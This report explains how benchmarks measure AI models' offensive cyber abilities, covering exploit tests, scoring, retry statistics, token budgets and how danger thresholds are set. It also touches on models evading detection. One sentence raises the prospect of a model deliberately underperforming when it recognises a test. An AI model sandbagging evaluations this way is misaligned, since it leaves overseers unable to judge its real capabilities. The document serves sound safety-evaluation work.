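*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) takes all its flaws from V8, Chrome's engine for web-page code. OpenAI tested Astra on a revised version of ExploitGym, with 869 tasks instead of 898. For SRE-Bench, security experts wrote 19 private programs and compiled them into 262 files (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*). Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges on real phones, databases, browsers and online services. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated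 networks, called ranges, where a model has to link many steps into one attack. A full attack on its range modelled on a company network takes 32 steps.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8 | Source code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix | Up to 16 graded steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the model's choice | Finding the flaw; the rest of the browser and its defences |
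| ExploitGym: 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw | Capturing a secret flag by running unauthorised code through the intended flaw | Finding the flaw; in the main test, standard defences |
| SRE-Bench: 262 files compiled from 19 programs | A compiled program, analysis tools and sometimes extra material such as a manual | Six objectives per file; a full solve needs all six | Building an exploit |
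| FrontierCyber: 226 challenges on real systems | A system, a starting position, tools and a goal | Obtaining a hidden value that only appears once the goal is reached | Avoiding detection, which Irregular lists as a possible addition |
| UK AI Security Institute ranges | A simulated network and a goal | Number of steps completed along the attack | Defenders who respond |

### How much the model learns in advance

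ExploitBench gives the model the published fix for each flaw, which shows where the flaw was, so the model hardly has to search for it. Lee and Brumley treat reaching the faulty code as mostly an exercise in reading the fix, and each of the nine models they tested did so on at least 38 of the 41 flaws. They do not give the model an input that triggers the flaw, whereas Wang and colleagues supply that input and by default withhold the fix. It is hard to say in general whether the fix or the input helps more.

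According to *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), testers using CVE-Bench, a set of web-application tasks by Zhu and colleagues, can give the model information about the flaw or make it find the flaw itself. A CVE-Bench pass rate therefore means little unless the tester reports which setting was used. OpenAI tests the search for flaws with SEC-Bench Pro, in which a model has to discover and demonstrate flaws in two browser engines. Astra scored 85.4% on it.

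In FrontierCyber, the model is not told whether a usable flaw exists. In one challenge, it starts from a phone app with no special permissions and must copy a file out of the Downloads folder. Irregular planted no flaw and suggests no route, and every model starts from the same position. Some challenges use older versions of software with publicly known flaws. Irregular labels these separately because exploiting a known flaw and discovering a new one are different abilities, but the headline figure for all 226 challenges combines both kinds.

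The builders of such a test do not know how hard their own challenges are, so Irregular predicts each one's difficulty from features such as the programming language, the defences and how closely other people have already examined the software. It then sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven Elite ones. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, so the predictions are rough, as Irregular accepts for any single challenge. Astra's overall score of 38.1% also depends on how many challenges Irregular put in each group. On the Easy challenges alone, Astra would have scored above a 50% threshold.

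Difficulty also changes over time, because flaws become public and vendors fix them, so Irregular compares models only on the same dated version of the set and at the same time.

SRE-Bench withholds the source code of the programs it tests models on. Spence and colleagues justify this by citing a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, 46.5% of which are in products from vendors that do not release source code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing the programs and a set of protections against analysis. SRE-Bench excludes exploitation because a model that failed to build an exploit might still have understood the program perfectly.

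A small experiment from the same work shows how much the choice of program matters. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 three data-compression programs, each compiled in the same eight ways. It fully solved all eight versions of both a short program written for the test and a well-known public program with a few changes, but only three versions of a long, newly written program. If the researchers had used only short private programs, GPT-5.5 would have looked close to perfect.

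### The mix of targets in ExploitGym

The first version of ExploitGym had 520 tasks from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These proportions reflect how many flaws the researchers could find and reproduce. They gathered 403 candidates for V8, for example, and could validate 185.

The proportions of different task types affect which model ranks first. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 overall, but had only 12 successes on the kernel tasks to GPT-5.5's 22. Wang and colleagues regard success against the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability, and a developer that agreed could reasonably give those tasks more weight or set a separate threshold for them.

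The origin of a flaw matters too. Many of the flaws come from fuzzing, in which a program feeds software unusual inputs until it crashes. Attackers can't always exploit these crashes. People who report flaws by hand tend to report serious ones, and among the V8 tasks the models had a higher success rate on human-reported flaws.

Some ExploitGym tasks may therefore be impossible, and the researchers have no reference exploit for most of them. Together, their runs, including some with a longer time limit, succeeded on 239 of the 898 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon's later score of 54.8% suggests that at least half the tasks are possible, which nobody could have shown in May. CVE-Bench has reference solutions showing that its tasks are possible, but it is far smaller. Under a capability trigger, impossible tasks lower scores, so a capable model is more likely to stay below the threshold.

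### Credit for part of an attack

Lee and Brumley object to scoring an exploit only as a success or a failure, and instead score 16 steps grouped into five tiers. A model first reaches the faulty code, then triggers the fault, then gains some control inside the browser engine, then extends that control beyond the engine's protective boundary, and finally runs code of its choice. A program checks most of the higher steps by giving the model small challenges with fresh random values. The model must pass three rounds in a row, so it can't get credit by repeating an earlier value. It can submit work for grading any number of times, and it keeps credit for every step it has passed.

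According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI turns these steps into a percentage by combining five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt ends with the model running its own code, the flaw scores 16 out of 16. Otherwise, the score is the number of different steps the model completed, divided by 16. OpenAI then averages the scores for the 41 flaws.

Here is an invented run on ten flaws:

| Result | Flaws | Steps earned per flaw |
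|---|---|---|
| Runs its own code | 2 | 16 |
| Gains control beyond the engine | 1 | 12 |
| Gains some control inside the engine | 5 | 8 |
| Only reaches the faulty code | 2 | 2 |

The model has earned 88 of 160 possible steps, so its score with partial credit is 55%. If only running code counts, as on ExploitGym, its pass rate is 20%. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) uses a third measure for ExploitBench, the share of runs that reach one of the top two tiers. The model scores 30% on that measure if each flaw counts as one run. It therefore reaches a 50% threshold only with partial credit.

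Partial credit also raises scores at the low end. A model that reads the fix, reaches the faulty code and gets no further on any flaw still scores 2 out of 16, or 12.5%.

A model's score can depend heavily on whether partial progress counts. In Lee and Brumley's main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and gained control inside the engine on 13, but never ran its own code. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 61.4% of the available credit but fully solved only 31.5% of the files that the researchers could grade.

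Partial credit is more useful as an early warning than scoring only complete successes, because it shows progress in models that cannot yet finish an exploit. It also matters when the attacker is skilled, since Wang and colleagues warn that skilled people could complete exploits that a model has begun. Scoring only complete successes better fits an attacker with no expertise, who can do little with a nearly finished exploit.

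Benchmark builders also have to decide whether a model gets credit for exploiting a flaw other than the one it was given. On one ExploitBench task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to run its own code. OpenAI cites this as a reason Astra's score of 100% may be too high. ExploitGym uses a second grader to reject successes of this sort. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags (25%) and received credit for 157, while GPT-5.5 captured 210 (23%) and received credit for 120. The two models are nearly level in flags captured but further apart in flags credited, so a developer deciding whether to release a model should look at both counts.

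Attempts that produce no gradable answer raise a similar problem. The public version of Astra refused so many SRE-Bench tasks on safety grounds that Spence and colleagues could grade only 181 of 262 files. It fully solved 149, which is 82% of the graded files and 57% of the whole set. The researchers report the higher figure and warn against treating it as a success rate for all 262. The higher figure is a better measure of what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, while the lower one is closer to what a user of the public version would get.

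### Choosing tasks by starting from the harm

Most of these sets began with flaws or programs that someone could collect or build. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, instead began with attacks and worked back to the tasks. They argue that advanced attacks are rare partly because some stages take months of skilled work. A model that greatly reduces the work in the most demanding stage could therefore open the whole attack to many more people, while speeding up a stage that already took little effort would change little.

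Researchers at Google DeepMind examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's threat analysts had catalogued. They also used reports by security companies and databases of major incidents. From this material they chose seven typical patterns of attack, including phishing and malware, that are common, do serious harm and seem likely to benefit from AI. They compare this set to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, which also needs updating as habits change.

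Next they divided each pattern into stages, from gathering information to stealing data or causing damage. For each stage they considered how much time, labour and expertise a human attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the stage against many targets. The demanding stages are bottlenecks. The researchers and outside partners then wrote 50 new challenges that each test at least one bottleneck skill. Some involve exploiting a flaw in a single system, others working without setting off monitoring software or moving through a simulated network. Twelve of the 50 challenges are hard, and Google later assessed Gemini 3 Pro on a set with the same total and the same number of hard challenges.

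Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50 challenges at least once, which is 24%, and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, which is 16%. The results by skill are more informative:

| Skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Staying hidden and covering tracks | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

This model would have scored 6% on a test that contained only exploit tasks, and the test would have missed what it did best. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that other tests neglect the later stages of an attack, such as avoiding detection. But they think the model did well at staying hidden partly because those challenges need fewer exact commands in a row, so the difference in scores between skills may partly reflect the design of the challenges.

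This is the most convincing way to choose tasks for a capability trigger, because each task comes with a reason why success would matter. It has two weaknesses. Records of past misuse show what attackers tried with earlier, weaker models, and may be a poor guide to what they will do with better ones. The researchers also want to measure how much money or time AI saves an attacker at each stage, but they publish solve rates. Somebody still has to judge how much a 40% solve rate would save.

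OpenAI built Sandbox Bench around an attack on software like its own, to show where it should strengthen its first layer of defence. All but one of the flaws in the benchmark were previously unknown. Astra solved four of five challenges on programs that run code, five of 14 on programs that read files, and one of three on programs that control outgoing traffic. Its overall score of 45.5% mostly reflects the programs that read files, because they account for 14 of the 22 challenges. For OpenAI's purpose, the result on programs that run code is probably more worrying.

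### Easier and harder than a real attack

In their main test, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. Lee and Brumley keep V8's own defences on, but they test the engine outside a full browser. On FrontierCyber, Irregular keeps a system's defences on wherever the test environment supports them, but one of Astra's successful attacks was on a browser whose protective sandbox was off. In ordinary use, the attacker would have needed another exploit to escape the sandbox.

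Few of these tests penalise a model for being detected. Irregular used a different set of 22 short tasks to measure evasion separately. Astra's average success rate was 100% on exploiting vulnerabilities and 52% on evasion, where it barely improved on its predecessor. A high score on an unmonitored target may therefore overstate what the model could do against a company with a competent security team.

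Limits on time and effort work in the other direction by lowering scores. On OpenAI's newer set of 20 V8 flaws, where an exploit counts only if it runs code, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's score partly to a limit of 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after half an hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours, the limit in the main test. A tight limit lowers the stronger model's score more, which is a problem for a test meant to detect dangerous ability.

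Testers disagree about whether it is fairest to limit turns, tokens or time. Lee and Brumley count turns because a time limit penalises models whose provider is slow that day. They note that under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with a token limit but no time limit. Time limits can affect coding scores too. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of 20 percentage points between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench, and it closed when they allowed more time.

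Weak targets and supplied descriptions raise a model's pass rate, while limits on its run lower it, and there is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. If a model scores below a threshold under a tight limit, the tester should run it for longer before concluding that it lacks the ability. If it scores above the threshold with the defences off, the tester can turn them on and see how many successes remain.

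## How certain is it that a model is above or below the line?

A test score is an estimate of what a model can do. If testers run the same tasks again, the score will change a little, because the model does not take the same steps each time. If they use different tasks of the same kind, it may change a lot more. Statistical methods can estimate the likely size of these errors, but they cannot correct for a harness or time limit that keeps the model from performing as well as it can.

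### What retries do to a small chance

Let p be the chance that a model succeeds at a task on a single attempt. It fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts do not affect one another, it fails k times in a row with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes a challenge that a leading model solved in 1.7% of its attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 16% in 10 attempts, 58% in 50, and 97% in 200.

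Google's rule requires one success in 10 to 200 attempts, depending on the model and the difficulty. The model in Irregular's example would probably fail its challenge with 10 attempts and almost certainly solve it with 200. To have an even chance of solving a challenge, a model needs a success rate of 6.7% per attempt with 10 attempts but only 0.35% with 200. A count such as Gemini 3 Pro's 11 out of 12 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts per challenge. The rule is still reasonable for a capability trigger, since many attackers can also retry.

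The formula exaggerates the benefit of retries if attempts tend to fail together. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists reasons they might, including shared caches and faults at the company that runs the model.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

In practice nobody knows p. A tester has n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded, and it is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased answer, and they used an unbiased estimator instead:

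pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 5 of 10 attempts, and the tester wants pass@3. Of the 120 possible groups of three attempts, 10 contain only failures, so the estimate is 110/120, or 91.7%. The shortcut gives 87.5%.

For a quality gate, the chance that all k attempts succeed, p^k, is often more useful. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure as pass^k, with the estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the same example, 10 of the 120 groups contain only successes, so the estimate is 8.3%, while the shortcut gives 12.5%. On average the shortcut underestimates pass@k, so a dangerous model looks weaker under a capability trigger. It also overestimates pass^k, which makes an erratic product look more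 reliable under a quality gate.

Jarmak advises teams to choose k according to how much damage one failed run would do in production. A high k also makes the gate sensitive to faulty checks. If a team runs 50 tasks five times each and the checks wrongly fail 1% of good runs, the chance of at least one false failure is 92%.

Testers should calculate either measure for each task and then average, because an overall pass rate doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. On the audit tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 69% of attempts. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would almost always succeed at least once in eight attempts, and it would succeed all eight times on only 5% of tasks. It actually succeeded at least once on 87% of tasks and all eight times on 44%, so it nearly always solved some tasks and nearly always failed others. Kimi K3 and Gemini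 3.8 Flash had almost the same single-attempt rates, 29% and 28%, so a gate based on single attempts would have treated them as equals. However, Gemini solved 18% of the tasks all eight times, while Kimi solved none of them that consistently.

Testers also cannot safely estimate pass@k for a k larger than the number of attempts they ran per task. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that such estimates are generally impossible without further assumptions, even with unlimited tasks. Suppose a model fails a task ten times. It may have no chance of success, or it may have a 1% chance per attempt, in which case it would still fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time. Over 200 attempts, a model with that 1% chance would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

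Retries help only someone who can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% on the first attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the grader's own tests to pick out a correct answer, and 44.5% when they picked the answer the model gave the highest average probability.

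GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench's compiled programs show the same gap between finding an answer and knowing that it is right. With its safeguards off and no limit on spending, Astra fully solved the files in 88.0% of attempts, and it solved 99.2% of them at least once in four attempts. But it solved only 191 of the 262 files (73%) every time, and had mixed results on 69. Spence and colleagues point out that a user would have to pick the correct answer without the private grader. An attacker can usually test whether an exploit worked, so pass@k is a fairer measure of exploitation than of understanding a compiled program.

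### The price of one success

Because an attacker pays for every attempt, Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success alongside the pass rate. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Attempts at the challenge with the 1.7% success rate cost $3.81 each on average, or about $224 per success. On another challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of attempts and each attempt cost $40.18, or about $965 per success. The first challenge is harder by pass rate, but an attacker could beat it for less than a quarter of the cost.

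These figures are averages. An attacker who spent $224 on the cheaper challenge would have about a 63% chance of success, and would need to spend about $667 for a 95% chance. The estimate can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. For example, if a 1.7% rate came from one success in 60 attempts, the true cost per success could plausibly be between $43 and $1,290.

Irregular thinks cost matters most for attackers who have little money, many possible targets and not much to lose from a failed attempt. For them, a 1% success rate may be no obstacle. Cost matters less for a state-backed group attacking one closely watched system, where a failure can alert the defenders or close off the route. Such a group needs a high chance of success within a few attempts, so the single-attempt rate is the better guide to what it could do.

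Cost estimates also go out of date as prices fall, and Irregular suggests publishing token counts alongside them. An attacker's costs may be higher than the tester's if the real target has active defences, or lower if the attacker has better tools. Even so, a developer that reports only "1.7%" leaves out the cost estimate that would show whether an ordinary criminal could afford the attack.

### How wide the range is on a small test

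A confidence interval gives a range of true pass rates compatible with the observed score. If testers repeat a test many times and calculate a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

The textbook method takes the observed pass rate, p, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n tasks. For 11 successes out of 12, this gives a range of 76% to 107%, but a pass rate can't exceed 100%. For 0 out of 13, it gives 0% to 0%, but 13 failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

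The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which works well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests and found that its intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For simple pass rates they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p and z = 1.96 is:

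(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges, which gives a Wilson interval of about 65% to 98.5%. Earlier Gemini models solved 6, which gives an interval of 25% to 75%, so the intervals overlap even though the score nearly doubled. The evidence of improvement is stronger than the overlap suggests, because the models attempted the same challenges. Gemini 3 Pro must have solved at least five that the earlier models failed, and can have failed at most one that they solved. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models task by task, since this removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

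When a model fails every task, it is useful to calculate the highest pass rate that is still plausible. A model with pass rate p fails all 13 of 13 independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^13. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 21%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 on simulated attacks is therefore compatible with a pass rate of one in five on attacks of that kind.

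The same calculation works for repeated attempts at one task. After ten failures, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 26%, and after 200 it is 1.5%. At $3.81 an attempt, 200 failures would cost $762, and the expected cost of a success could still be as low as $256. Irregular asks testers to state how much they spent before giving up on a task, because failure after $10,000 is much better evidence that a model can't do the task than failure after $2.

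Comparisons between models on one long test have the same problem. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The Wilson intervals are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%, so these attempts alone do not establish which model is better.

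### More attempts do not make more tasks

These calculations treat tasks as independent draws from a larger population. Miller states this assumption explicitly, imagining that a test's questions were picked at random from an endless supply. Builders of exploit tests cannot sample this way. An interval around the score shows the uncertainty from having few tasks, but it leaves out the error from a poor selection of tasks, and the size of that error is unknown.

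A developer may want to know how well a model does on these particular tasks, or how well it would do on all tasks of the kind. With enough attempts it can measure the former as precisely as it likes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why this does not work for the latter. For M tasks with N attempts each:

variance of the average score = V/M + A/(M × N)

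V measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and A measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts reduce only the A term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points.

Miller considers a case in which a model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts reduce the variance of the estimated overall pass rate by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After the first few attempts, a tester who wants a more precise overall pass rate should spend the money on new tasks.

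### Related tasks carry less information

Many test sets contain groups of tasks with a common source. SRE-Bench's 262 files, for example, come from 19 programs, an average of 13.8 each. A model that succeeds on one version of a program is more likely to succeed on the others, so each additional version adds less information than a new program would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. If n tasks come in groups of average size m, and r is the correlation between results within a group, then:

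design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective number of tasks = n / design effect

With r = 0.5, the design effect for SRE-Bench is 1 + 12.8 × 0.5, or about 7.4. The 262 files then carry about as much information as 35 independent tasks. The result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation within a program | Equivalent independent tasks | 95% margin around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 262 | ±6 points |
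| 0.1 | 115 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | 35 | ±16 points |
| 1 | 19 | ±21 points |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true correlation probably differs between models. GPT-5.5 did far better on two of the three compression programs than on the third, which suggests that results cluster by program. But Spence and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 5.33 out of 6 on one set of unprotected files and 0.32 on protected versions of the same programs. That model's scores on two files from one program could therefore differ as much as its scores on files from two different programs.

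Miller used real results from Anthropic's models to calculate how much grouped questions increase the standard error. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the grouping. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction still gives intervals that are too narrow when the test is small, and that a Bayesian model of the groups did better.

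All of the flaws in ExploitBench come from Chrome's V8 engine, so nobody can estimate from its scores how much results would differ on another program. A high score is good evidence that a model can exploit V8, but any conclusion about other software needs a separate argument that the skills carry over.

### Why a low score is weaker evidence than a high one

Chance can move a score in either direction, but most faults in the test conditions lower it. A high score shows that a model can do the tasks, provided it had not seen the answers and the grading was correct, but a model with a low score might have done better with different tools, more time or different instructions.

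The token limit is one of the most important of these conditions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones, and recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow.

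To show how the token budget could affect a decision, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A gain of that size would take a model past many possible thresholds, though AISI says its own samples were too small for precise success rates. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average, so the larger budget becomes expensive only when attempts are repeated over many tasks.

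AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, so that it can compare new models with old ones, but it acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. A low token limit is reasonable for tracking trends, but failure under one doesn't show that a model lacks an ability.

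Larger computing budgets do not help on every task. A later AISI study, reported by The Decoder, found no further gain on a set of medical questions and concluded that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work by running code or testing an exploit. Exploit tests are therefore among the most likely to understate ability under a tight limit. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks.

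A tester can check for this problem by plotting the success rate against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the budget limit, the score is a lower bound. AISI suggests using the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. With a smaller budget, runs often stop before they can succeed, and with a larger one, the tester spends money on runs that have already gone wrong. This is a good way to estimate an attacker's costs, but a tester who wants to rule out an ability should keep raising the budget until the success rate stops rising.

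Other settings can matter just as much. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5.8% of files per attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8% at the maximum, so it could fall above or below a 50% threshold depending on that setting. Chen and colleagues found that the best amount of randomness depends on the number of attempts. One of their models did best with little randomness when given one attempt and with much more when given 100, because varied attempts are more likely to include one that works.

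Refusals also lower scores, but a tester can bound their effect. The public version of Astra produced no gradable result for 81 SRE-Bench files, largely because it refused. Its score is 57% if those files count as failures and 88% if they count as successes. The higher figure matches its single-attempt rate with the safeguards off. The harness and budget also differed, so the match is partly luck, but in this case the cautious choice of counting those files as successes gave a score much closer to the model's real ability.

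A model might also deliberately do worse than it can when it recognises a test, and a confidence interval makes no allowance for that.

### Comparing a bound with the line

A developer that compares only the observed score with a threshold ignores this uncertainty. It can instead compare one end of the interval with the threshold. Under a quality gate, the developer should ship only if the lower bound is at or above the threshold. Under a capability trigger, it should treat the model as below the threshold only if the upper bound is below it.

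With the line at 50%, the model that solved 12 of 20 tasks has one-sided 95% Wilson bounds of 42% and 76%. It does not pass the quality gate, because its lower bound is under 50%, but it does set off the capability trigger, because its upper bound is over 50%. A model that solved only 8 of the 20 would also set off the trigger, because its upper bound is 58%.

With a line at 50% and independent tasks, the results fall into three groups:

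| Tasks in the test | Clearly above the line | Unresolved | Clearly below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 or more | 7 to 13 | 6 or fewer |
| 100 | 59 or more | 42 to 58 | 41 or fewer |
| 500 | 269 or more | 232 to 268 | 231 or fewer |

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) used a rule of this type in an experiment with a small AI model whose proposals an outside program had to approve. The rule was fixed in advance, compared two one-sided 95% bounds with a threshold, and allowed three outcomes. Fixing the rule in advance matters because a developer that sees the score first can choose a confidence level that gives the answer it wants. Jarmak likewise advises teams to record their release rule before they run the tests.

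Low thresholds require more tasks than many exploit tests contain. To show with 95% confidence that a model's pass rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 independent tasks with no successes. A 5% threshold requires 59. Google's 13 simulated attacks were too few to meet either standard.

The rule would also have made it harder for OpenAI to justify placing Astra below the High level in AI self-improvement. Astra's score of 32 out of 41 research bugs has a one-sided upper bound of about 87%. Under the rule, the test alone could support OpenAI's conclusion only if the unpublished threshold was above that bound.

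Stricter rules can delay real improvements. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated release decisions for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its simple rule approved a new version if the observed pass rate was no more than three points below the old one. A strict statistical rule consistently approved fewer versions that were truly worse, but it also approved somewhat fewer real improvements (71.5% to 99.4%, depending on the conditions, compared with 76.7% to 99.8% for the simple rule). A looser version of the statistical rule sometimes gave no better protection than the simple one, so a developer has to choose how much delay to accept in return for approving fewer worse versions.

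Using the upper confidence bound for a capability trigger causes more false alarms, especially on small tests. The developer can reduce them by adding tasks, which narrows the interval. It should also give the model generous budgets and count refusals as successes, because the bound accounts only for chance variation. Google says it allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical level.

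The choice of bound also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. If a model triggers safeguards only when the lower bound is above the line, a developer can avoid them by running a small test with a wide interval. If the developer has to bring the upper bound below the line, a small test makes that harder, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

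## Where should the line be set?

Developers and researchers have based thresholds on human experts' scores, experts' opinions, the results of simple programs, the hardest step of an attack, and earlier models' scores. Many of the numbers below come from biology because OpenAI publishes the reasoning behind its biology thresholds, but publishes its cybersecurity test scores without thresholds.

### Human experts

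OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices, and the company thinks that what novices mainly lack is practical laboratory skill. To test for it, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write out 52 procedures they had used themselves. The scientists then wrote three questions about each, in which someone has made a realistic mistake and the experiment has failed. The model has to find and fix the mistake. Twelve independent experts took this test, TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI drew its line at 36.4%, the score at the 80th percentile. It applied the same standard to two other tests:

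| Test | Experts who took it | Line (80th percentile) | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 | 31% | 55.8% |
| Errors in published procedures, 108 questions | 19 | 54% | 41.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% |

Expert-level skill corresponds to a pass rate of 31% on one test and 54% on another. A 50% threshold for all three tests would have been well above expert level on two and slightly below it on the third.

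A threshold based on expert scores depends on who took the test. With twelve people, the 80th percentile is roughly the score of the third best, and there is a 7% chance (0.8^12) that all twelve fall below the true 80th percentile of experts like them. The threshold also depends on which expert the model is compared with. On the virology test the average expert scored 22.1%, so a model that scored 27% would beat the average expert but stay below OpenAI's line.

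A more basic weakness is that a high score shows the model has expert knowledge, but not that a novice could use it. For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues suggest giving the same tasks to people at several skill levels, with only internet search to help them, and using their scores as a baseline for what each kind of attacker can already do. They acknowledge that study volunteers may not share real attackers' motives or constraints.

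METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, measures difficulty by experts' time instead. A model reaches its cyber line when it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours, at a cost no higher than the expert's. This line is easy to understand and test, but neither the eight hours nor the 50% comes from an estimate of harm. GPT-5.5 may already be past it, since it solved all six of AISI's tasks that take experts more than eight hours.

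### Surveys and simple programs

Some abilities have no convenient human baseline. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI introduced three tests in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments. In one, the model is given about half the measurements from a study of altered versions of a human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI set the line at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A perfect prediction scores 1, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI describes the lines on all three tests as preliminary and "difficult" to set.

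The experts had to name a worrying score on a test that no model known to be dangerous had taken, so nobody can check their answers against experience. OpenAI also reports the final number but not how much the experts' answers varied. If most of the 14 answered close to 0.60, the threshold is better supported than if their answers ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

A simple program can serve as a cheaper baseline. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, models competed against Ledidi, a free design program, to design DNA sequences, and the threshold was a 90% win rate. Ledidi is fairly basic and already available to anyone, so OpenAI reasoned that only a model that nearly always beat it was likely to have a new kind of ability. Astra won 11.27% of the time.

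Such a baseline shows what people can do without the model, but not how far above it the danger starts. On another OpenAI test, about engineering viruses to carry genes, an openly available protein model scored 0.288 and Astra scored 0.528, while the line is set at 0.600. OpenAI relied on expert advice to decide how far above the baseline to set the line.

### The hardest step of an attack

A threshold can also be based on the structure of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack as a chain of stages that must all succeed. The attack's chance of success is then the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the earlier stages succeeded.

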